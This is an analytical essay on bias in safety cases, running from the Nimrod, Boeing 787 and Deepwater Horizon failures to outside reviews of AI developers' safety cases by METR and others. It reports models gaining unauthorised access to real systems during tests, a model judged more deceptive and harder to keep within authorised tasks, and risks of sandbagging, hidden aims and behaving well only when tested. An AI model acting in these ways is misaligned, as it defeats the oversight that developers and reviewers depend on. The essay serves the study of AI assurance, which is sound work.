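Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks part of the problem is the task itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. She proposes having engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who wrote that safety cases should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

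Leveson's argument applies even to engineers who have nothing to gain, because the assignment itself gives them a hypothesis to confirm. The experiments on people arguing for an assigned ballot measure, and on bargainers who listed the weaknesses in their own case, offer some support, but none of the participants were engineers writing about machines they knew well.

The Nimrod is an awkward example for Leveson because BAE's engineers did write down the hazard that mattered, H73, but nobody followed it up. Her remedy would have saved XV230 only if someone had been responsible for investigating H73 until they had either shown that the duct could start a fire or found a good reason why it couldn't.

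Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, doubts that safety cases create any special bias. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list exchange, said that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment whether or not the regulator asks for a safety case, and that he saw no systematic bias in the engineers he knew. Leveson (2014) rejected his narrow definition of confirmation bias in the same exchange, saying that psychologists don't use it.

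Ladkin's comparison is useful because the equipment is the same and only the form of regulation differs. But if the arguments are the same under both forms, both could be equally biased. His impression that the engineers are unbiased is weaker evidence, since most people find it hard to see bias in colleagues whose conclusions they share.

### Safety work that couldn't have found the problem

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. The term applies only when someone has carried out a particular check, meant or believed it to be informative, and come away with the same belief about safety as before. This failure can affect an attempt to show danger as easily as an attempt to show safety.

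Their clearest example is the Boeing 787, which had two serious battery failures in January 2013. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for stray debris and for wrinkles inside the cells. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either, so a clean scan was no evidence that a battery was free of those defects.

GS Yuasa drove a nail through a single cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and American regulators reviewed the result. The four organisations agreed, but they were all relying on the same few tests. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would give off smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but the two failures happened within the first 52,000.

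In other cases a test reveals the problem and people explain the result away. Before the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, three laboratory tests showed that the cement mixture was unstable, and the people responsible blamed the tests. On the rig, the crew tested whether the cement was keeping oil and gas out of the well. Pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero. They attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, and moved on to a different test that they could interpret as a pass.

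Rae and Alexander connect this to motivated scepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome results more critically than welcome ones. But an honest person will sometimes blame the test too. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that the cement is sound, and that a test always detects bad cement but fails good cement one time in ten. She should still be 91 percent sure after one failed test, about 50 percent sure after a second, and 9 percent sure after a third.

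So if the tests fail independently, it can be reasonable to dismiss the first bad result but not the third. The bladder effect, if real, would have spoiled every test of that kind, so the failures would not have been independent. An engineer who wanted the cement to be sound would have found this theory attractive, but so might one who was simply very sure that it was.

QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case also fits Rae and Alexander's definition of probative blindness, although the aircraft wasn't one of their cases. Staff who hadn't read the reports would have signed whether the reports were good or bad, so the ministry could learn nothing from the signature about the quality of BAE's work. A reviewer can see this without knowing why the staff didn't read the reports, so probative blindness is easier to establish than motivated error. Establishing it may be enough for someone who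 only wants to know how much to trust a check.

### Did the method fail, or only the people using it?

Defenders of safety cases say the Nimrod's was simply a bad one. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepted Leveson's point about confirmation bias but replied that good systems deal with it by having a regulator challenge each case rigorously, as the British and Australian offshore oil regulators do. He called the Nimrod "a seriously flawed safety case model" and objected to how heavily Leveson relied on it. He added that detailed rules have the same weakness, because they also amount to a promise that a company will be safe if it follows them.

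Wilkinson cited a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Wilkinson had helped develop the British and Australian offshore systems, so he knew them well and had a reason to think highly of them.

Other specialists take a middle position. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce an unbiased safety case.

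Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish the method either. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that the purpose is to find danger. Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion but agreed that the wording of a task affects how people do it. The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). They write about safety cases for AI and regard box-ticking as a misuse of the method. The British military's current manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the old name and has a chapter on pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

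The defenders' reply that bad practice was to blame is plausible, since much of the Nimrod work went unread. But it becomes untestable if people call a safety case good practice while the aircraft flies and bad practice once it crashes, because no accident could count against the method. Defenders need to say beforehand what a good case looks like, and to accept that the evidence is against the method if good cases fail as often as bad ones.

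The ministry's team and QinetiQ were also both supposed to check BAE's work, which is the sort of challenge Wilkinson recommends. Wilkinson could fairly answer that neither was an outside regulator. QinetiQ was an adviser and was not formally the auditor, according to slides from the IET, a British engineering institution. So the case is good evidence that having a reviewer isn't enough, but weak evidence about what a regulator with the power to refuse permission would have done.

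### What an inquiry can't establish

In 2004, H73 was one entry among many in the hazard list, but anyone who reads the list after the fire will look for it first. Haddon-Cave's judgment that people should have recognised its importance may therefore be partly hindsight. His findings about unread reports and undisclosed gaps are less open to this doubt, because those would have been failures even if the aircraft had never caught fire.

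Hindsight makes motives especially hard to judge. Rae and Alexander point out that actions alone cannot show whether people behaved reasonably on a false belief or unreasonably on a true one. They therefore assume that people acted reasonably, which means their case studies can't be used as evidence that nobody behaved badly. They also think that testimony such as "I should have known" or "I could not have known" reveals more about the witness's state of mind after the accident than before it.

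The physical facts can also stay in dispute. Most of XV230's wreckage disappeared, and investigators had to work from photographs and recording equipment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes a BAE statement that the cause "will never finally be determined". Haddon-Cave had no doubt about what ignited the fuel, but he could identify only the most likely source of the fuel.

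A more basic limit is that inquiries study disasters. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 safety cases contain many unresolved hazards, and that 10 of the 1,000 systems have a serious accident, including 3 from the group of 300. The accident rate is then 1 percent in both groups, so the unresolved hazards made no difference. An investigator of any of those 3 accidents would still find that hazards had been neglected, and might well blame the accident on that. To know whether neglect matters, we would need equally thorough studies of systems that didn't fail. Wilkinson and Leveson agree that there has been little rigorous research on how well safety cases work.

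XV230 was nearly one of the systems that nobody investigates. The air force had planned to retire XV230's type of Nimrod in 2006, and Haddon-Cave thought the aircraft would probably have left service before September if its replacement had not been late. BAE would still have left the same hazards open, and QinetiQ would still have signed the same reports without reading them. Like Clifford's shipowner with a lucky ship, they would not have been found out, and the safety case would have been recorded as one that had worked.

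## What outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases have found

Haddon-Cave judged the Nimrod's safety case after the aircraft had burned, but reviewers of AI safety cases usually have no accident to work back from. They often have to judge a claim that a model lacks some property that testing might not reveal even if the model had it.

### What a test can show about a model

Developers test a model by giving it set tasks and recording what it does. In their safety cases, they then claim things the tests do not directly record, such as that the model has no hidden aims or lacks a dangerous ability.

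Abilities are easier to test than aims. A model that does something dangerous in a test has the ability to do it. If it fails, the testers may have set the task badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Good behaviour in a test doesn't show that a model has no hidden aims, because the model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

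Suppose one model in ten has hidden aims, and models without them always pass a set of tests. A model with hidden aims always passes if it recognises the tests, and passes one time in ten if it doesn't. If such models never recognise the tests, a pass lowers the chance that a model has hidden aims from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If they recognise the tests half the time, a pass lowers it to about 6 percent, and if they recognise them nine times in ten, to about 9 percent.

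Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its Claude models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often, so its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend). OpenAI also admitted that it would probably fail to catch the model sandbagging covertly. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested the model, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

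Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). But the November 2026 system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. The model may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both, and the lower count of improper actions isn't enough to tell which.

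A reviewer therefore cannot observe whether the model has the property, or whether the developer would have interpreted the same results differently without a product to sell.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. This argument doesn't require proof that the model's aims are good. A shopkeeper would be making the same kind of argument if she wrote that her nephew can't steal from the till because he doesn't know how to open it.

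The first branch of the argument is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, because it did poorly on tasks designed to measure them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. Following Leveson's advice,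 they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this, but they gave their verdicts in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from DeepMind's tests |
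|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the test tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The argument is less well supported when it infers what the model could do elsewhere from what it did in the tests. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and in real use the model might have tools or accumulated information that it lacked in the tests.

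The model needs to lack only one of the two abilities, but sandbagging would spoil the tests for both. If there were a 60 percent chance that it lacked each ability, and the two were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that it lacked at least one. If both sets of results are misleading for the same reason, having two sets adds much less than this calculation implies.

### A premise that rests on an analogy

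Barrett and colleagues also questioned the first branch. DeepMind started from the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They called this an intuitive analogy between models and employees, and a weak one because models work faster and produce more than people can realistically check.

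They also found historical counterexamples, in which faulty software caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

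These incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's premise was about people who intend harm, but they still count against it because a change that gets through ordinary checks by accident might also get through if somebody made it on purpose. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which begins at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the financial threshold. CrowdStrike's loss passes the threshold, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

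Several other criticisms were that the case was vague. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as exploratory research. They judged the case by the standard for deployment decisions, which would be too strict for exploratory research.

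Barrett and colleagues say that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can affect safety cases that developers write themselves, but don't conclude that either affected DeepMind's. They praise DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and call the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its possible defeaters. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field.

Honest error is a fair reading. A developer trying to protect a belief would be unlikely to publish doubts about it alongside the argument, and people who work in offices naturally compare a model to an employee. But if every developer's safety case has similar gaps, that doesn't rule out a motive, because every developer also has a similar stake in the answer. Vavova's point about agreement among people who share an influence applies here too.

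The reviewers aren't neutral either. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used to judge DeepMind's argument. They had also chosen to look for faults, and Little and Nunnari found that arguing for an assigned side shifts people's opinions. We should give less weight to the reviewers' judgment of how serious the gaps are, but the CrowdStrike outage is evidence against DeepMind's premise regardless of who cites it.

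### What METR found when it asked for details

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has had more access to developers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

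For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review, and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. To check for misrepresentation, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers. It managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

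METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low. Its main disagreement was about the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intent. METR thought the model might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested hadn't distorted the test results.

A model's written reasoning is better evidence if training hasn't taught the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR asked how much pressure training had put on the reasoning, and Anthropic said it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

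The first answer was convenient for Anthropic, but a busy engineer with no stake in it might also have given it from memory. A deliberate lie seems unlikely, because Anthropic reported the correction itself. METR didn't need to know whether the error was motivated or honest to expose it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it recorded its view as "Uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. If that claim is false, a clean assessment is much weaker evidence about the model's goals.

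METR added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. The Nimrod's defenders also relied on a clean record. Weeks of widespread use are decent evidence about a model's abilities, since somebody would probably have discovered a dramatic one, but weaker evidence about hidden aims that the model might act on only in rare circumstances.

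A record of no incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all three happened during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

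Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it realised that the scan had missed some records, which included a fourth incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had counted the absence of major incidents in the model's favour in March, after the early version had broken into a real system, but neither organisation seems to have known about the break-in then. METR was referring to public use, so its statement may still be correct. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

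### Sixteen members of staff

METR's sharpest criticism of Anthropic's evidence was about a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate research, because most of its tests of how well a model can work alone had become too easy to be informative. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the employees thought it could.

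Five of them had initially answered differently, three saying that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR objected that Anthropic had followed up on its staff survey only with people whose answers implied higher risk. If any of the other 11 respondents had misread the question in a way that made their answers imply lower risk, nobody would have found out. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40 percent. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to help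 rule the capability in or out, and described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

This could be motivated scepticism, but an honest researcher might also follow up on a few surprising answers, especially if they seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. METR read summaries of the follow-ups and saw no reason to think they had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also corrected its own account. In March it wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. Anthropic later told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR clarified this in its May review.

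METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This agreement doesn't show how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

### More access, and who grants it

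In its next report, *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most of its behaviour without the company knowing. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. These four grounds may be less independent than they look. If Anthropic judged its earlier models by similar tests, evaluation awareness could have misled it about those models too. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

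METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The company shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It could remove confidential information from this review, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

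With this access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the result. But the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so other people can't fully check the reasoning.

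METR also has incentives that could bias its reviews. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them. That is better than the arrangement in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. But developers still decide who gets access, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. An organisation that studies catastrophic risks also has a reason to find some. METR usually concludes that the risk is low but that the argument for this needs work. That conclusion suits both motives, though it may also be correct.

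### Decisions that cost the developer something

Bad news from someone with a reason to give good news deserves more attention. In the earlier example, the odds that the nephew was honest began at 4 to 1, and his biased aunt's letter barely raised them. If she had refused to vouch for him, the odds would have fallen to 4 to 5, because she would refuse to vouch for 20 percent of thieves but only 4 percent of honest applicants.

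In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and harder to keep within its authorised tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use.

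The decision is good evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had a problem. It also shows that OpenAI's tests can produce results the company doesn't want and that the company sometimes acts on them, so the tests are stronger evidence than QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case.

The delay is weaker evidence of how OpenAI judges facts it can't observe. The bad behaviour showed up in the tests, so nobody had to decide what a clean result meant. A company that acts on bad behaviour it has seen may still be far too trusting of a model that passes its tests. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and releasing a model that deceived its users might have harmed the company more. We also don't know how many borderline models OpenAI has approved.

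Anthropic has also published unwelcome findings. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it hadn't noticed earlier. Critics can point to other statements that favor the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by one critic, Nathan Calvin, that includes a letter to Congress about the incidents with real computer systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the letter. The misconfiguration was real, but it was also the most comfortable explanation for the company.

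Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing decisions that had cost the company something, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Sometimes they would be right. But a critic who treats findings unwelcome to the company as public relations and welcome ones as bias makes the accusation of bias impossible to test.

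Employees can also act against their own interests. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough. His warning deserves weight because he knew how OpenAI wrote these documents and gave up a job to criticise it. But someone who has given up a job in protest also has a motive to believe that the protest was justified.

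### Motives on both sides

The dispute over whether AI models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake, concerns a fact even harder to observe than a hidden aim, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. In October 2026 Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain about the question, announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", on the grounds that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Each view is convenient for a company that sells models. Such a company owes its models nothing if they can't suffer, while the possibility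 that they can makes Anthropic look conscientious and its product remarkable, although the ban also restricts paying customers. Even if Suleyman is right that the belief would make models hard to control, that would not show that they lack feelings.

Disputes about how dangerous AI is have the same problem. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias before moving into AI alignment research, argues that motivated reasoning can affect both optimists and pessimists. Optimists may want to look forward to a bright future, while pessimists may be attached to a theory, a group, or an image of themselves as farsighted and willing to face doom. Neither needs a financial stake. Herd thinks bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in predictions about AI, and doesn't claim to know which side is right.

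Herd also argues that small biases compound. People can be biased in which questions they ask, which evidence they look for, how they judge it, what they remember and which experts they trust. If each of these five biases multiplied the odds of a favoured conclusion by 1.3, a figure invented for illustration, together they would multiply them by about 3.7. This may overstate the effect, because the biases overlap. For example, someone who trusts only experts they agree with will also look for evidence that supports their view. Long study of a subject also gives people more chances to meet good objections.

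Even if both sides are biased, their biases may differ in size, so the truth needn't lie halfway between them. Developers have far more money at stake than most of their critics, but a critic's reputation can depend just as heavily on being right. Developers also decide which tests to run and which results to publish, so their bias can affect the evidence everyone else has to use. A critic's bias more often affects only how the critic reads that evidence, and others can correct for it by reading the evidence themselves.

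## Tests a reviewer could apply to a developer's safety case

If everyone in the dispute over AI has a stake in it, a reviewer might decide to ignore motives and judge a developer's safety case on its merits. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the employer who calls the shop about the camera doesn't need to know how the shopkeeper feels about her nephew.

That would be enough if reviewers could see everything the developer saw, but they usually can't. The developer chooses which tests to run, which runs to count and which results to mention. The reviewer has to guess what is missing, and the guess should depend partly on how much the developer wanted a particular answer.

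Honest and motivated errors also need different remedies. A safety case might treat clean test results as proof that a model has no hidden aims, without considering that the model might have recognised the tests. If this is an honest error, the reviewer can point it out, and the developer will run better tests and accept the results. If the developer's staff are eager to release the model, they may interpret the better tests just as generously. Somebody else then has to judge the results, preferably without knowing what depends on them. Independent judgement does less to correct an honest error, because outsiders can rely on the same poor evidence, as the four organisations that assessed the Boeing 787's battery did.

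A reviewer can use six tests to look for patterns that wishful thinking would produce. Safety specialists have recommended some of them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, advise developers to let outside challengers attack a safety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises on what a case should state in advance. The other tests are inferences from experiments and field records on motivated error, so they have less support.

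| Test | Record it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer fix its thresholds before seeing the results? | Dated thresholds, lodged with an outsider | Partly from *Lessons from External Review*, partly inferred from drug-trial registers |
| Did it examine welcome and unwelcome results equally hard? | A log of every run, rerun and reinterpretation | Inference from research on motivated scepticism |
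| Did assessors judge the evidence before learning the release stakes? | Each assessor's first opinion, and when they learned what | Inference from the adviser experiments |
| Would it accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion? | Written answers from before the test | Inference from Bayes' rule |
| Did its claims grow vaguer after bad results? | Every dated version of the claims | Inference from experiments on untestable beliefs |
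| Have challengers tried to defeat the case? | A list of doubts, with who raised each and what settled it | Barrett, Fox and colleagues |

### Thresholds and reruns

A developer who decides what counts as dangerous only after seeing a model's scores can always set the threshold just above them. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that a safety case explain what behaviour would make it invalid. One reason is that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are working to give their models.

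A developer also needs to say in advance what it will do if a model meets a threshold. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its externally released models to do so. OpenAI reported this unwelcome finding plainly, but still released the model, with stronger safeguards. To judge that decision, a reviewer would want to know what OpenAI had previously said it would do in that situation.

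An honest developer can fail this test if it sets a threshold before anyone understands the measurement and then has to move it. Anthropic's tests of how well a model can work alone, for example, became too easy to be informative. A motivated developer can pass by choosing a threshold that almost any model would satisfy. A reviewer can check for this by asking how a model already known to be dangerous would have scored.

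Reruns are a less obvious way to get a welcome answer. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer accepts any pass but reruns a failed test up to three times, the model's chance of passing rises to 59 percent. The staff may have a respectable reason for every rerun, such as a software fault, but never look for such faults after a pass.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published its announcement, withdrew it, and put it back the same afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, then went back to 4.2. On a hard mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8 percent to 78, then rose to 83.

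Several of the changes made Astra look better, but some didn't. Two Anthropic models gained a point or two on a health-care test, and OpenAI doubled a cybersecurity score for its own older model. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by the changes, since test settings often shift in the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to report what they had changed.

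These scores mostly measured ability, and no safety case depended on them. The archived copies show only the scores that changed. To apply the test of equal scrutiny, a reviewer would need to know how often OpenAI reran each evaluation, including the reruns that left the score unchanged.

Even a complete log can mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic followed up on its survey of 16 employees, it contacted only the five whose answers implied higher risk. The chance of picking exactly those five at random was 1 in 4,368, so the scrutiny was certainly unequal. But those answers were also the surprising ones, and people check surprising answers even when they are being honest.

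To tell motivated error from honest error, a reviewer could look at how the developer responds to surprisingly good results. If a new model does far better on a safety test than anyone forecast, an honest developer should suspect the test about as much as if the model had done far worse. Staff need to write down their forecasts before the test, since almost any result can seem expected afterwards.

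### Hiding the stakes, and reversing the conclusion

Advisers who learned of a commission before seeing the evidence gave more self-serving advice. A developer could therefore ask some assessors how strong the evidence is before telling them whether a release depends on it. The stakes should affect how sure a company needs to be, but they don't change what the tests show, so assessors can give a probability and someone else can decide whether it is good enough.

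*Lessons from External Review* also recommends that reviewers estimate the remaining risk and pick out the weakest parts of the case before they read the developer's own assessment, and that they do this alone before discussing it as a group. There is some evidence that discussion then helps. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with those of researchers in a different pair 53 percent of the time. After discussion, their strong preferences agreed 68 percent of the time. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal.

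Most staff at an AI company know when the next release is due, so an honest developer may be unable to find expert assessors who don't know the stakes. Failing to hide the stakes is therefore not evidence of a motive. Hiding them tests for a motive only if some assessors, chosen at random, learn the stakes before judging and the rest learn them afterwards. A difference between the two groups' judgments would be hard to explain without a motive, and the test requires no deception.

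A reviewer can also ask what the developer would have made of the opposite result. Suppose its staff are 90 percent sure that a model has no hidden aims, and 95 percent sure that it will pass a particular test. If a pass would raise their confidence to 94 percent, a failure has to lower it to 14 percent, because the two possibilities must average out to the 90 percent they started with:

0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14 = 90

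If the developers admit that after a failure they would blame the test and still be 80 percent sure the model is safe, a pass justifies only about 90.5 percent confidence. They can't treat the test as strong evidence if the model passes and weak evidence if it fails. To catch this, the reviewer has to get them to write down before the test how confident they would be after each result, because afterwards only the result that occurred will seem worth thinking about.

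A developer who relies on a staff survey to show that a model can't automate research should be prepared to believe a similar survey showing that the model can. But an honest person with a strong prior will rightly want more evidence for a surprising conclusion than for an expected one, so it is fairer to ask how far each survey should move the odds than whether it would be convincing by itself.

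### Claims that grow vaguer

People who read unwelcome findings about same-sex marriage were more inclined to call the issue a matter of opinion. A developer could similarly claim that a model "does not deceive users" and then, after a bad result, switch to claiming that it is "broadly aligned with human values", which no test could refute.

Honest people also withdraw claims when the evidence goes against them, so a reviewer has to distinguish a claim that has become vaguer from one that has become narrower. "The model did not deceive users in these 500 conversations" is narrower than "The model does not deceive users", but anyone with the transcripts can check it.

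A reviewer could apply this test to OpenAI's change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card. Six days after publication, OpenAI added caveats about what its alignment tests could establish and specified which of them it had built after training the model. The second change made the document easier to check, so the revision looks more like honest narrowing than retreat. A reviewer could still ask whether anyone had reconsidered the release, which had already happened. If a developer narrows a claim but keeps the decision it was meant to support, the decision may never have depended on the claim.

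### Challengers, defeaters and counter-cases

Assurance 2.0, a method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply to AI, breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company and to have the explicit job of finding flaws.

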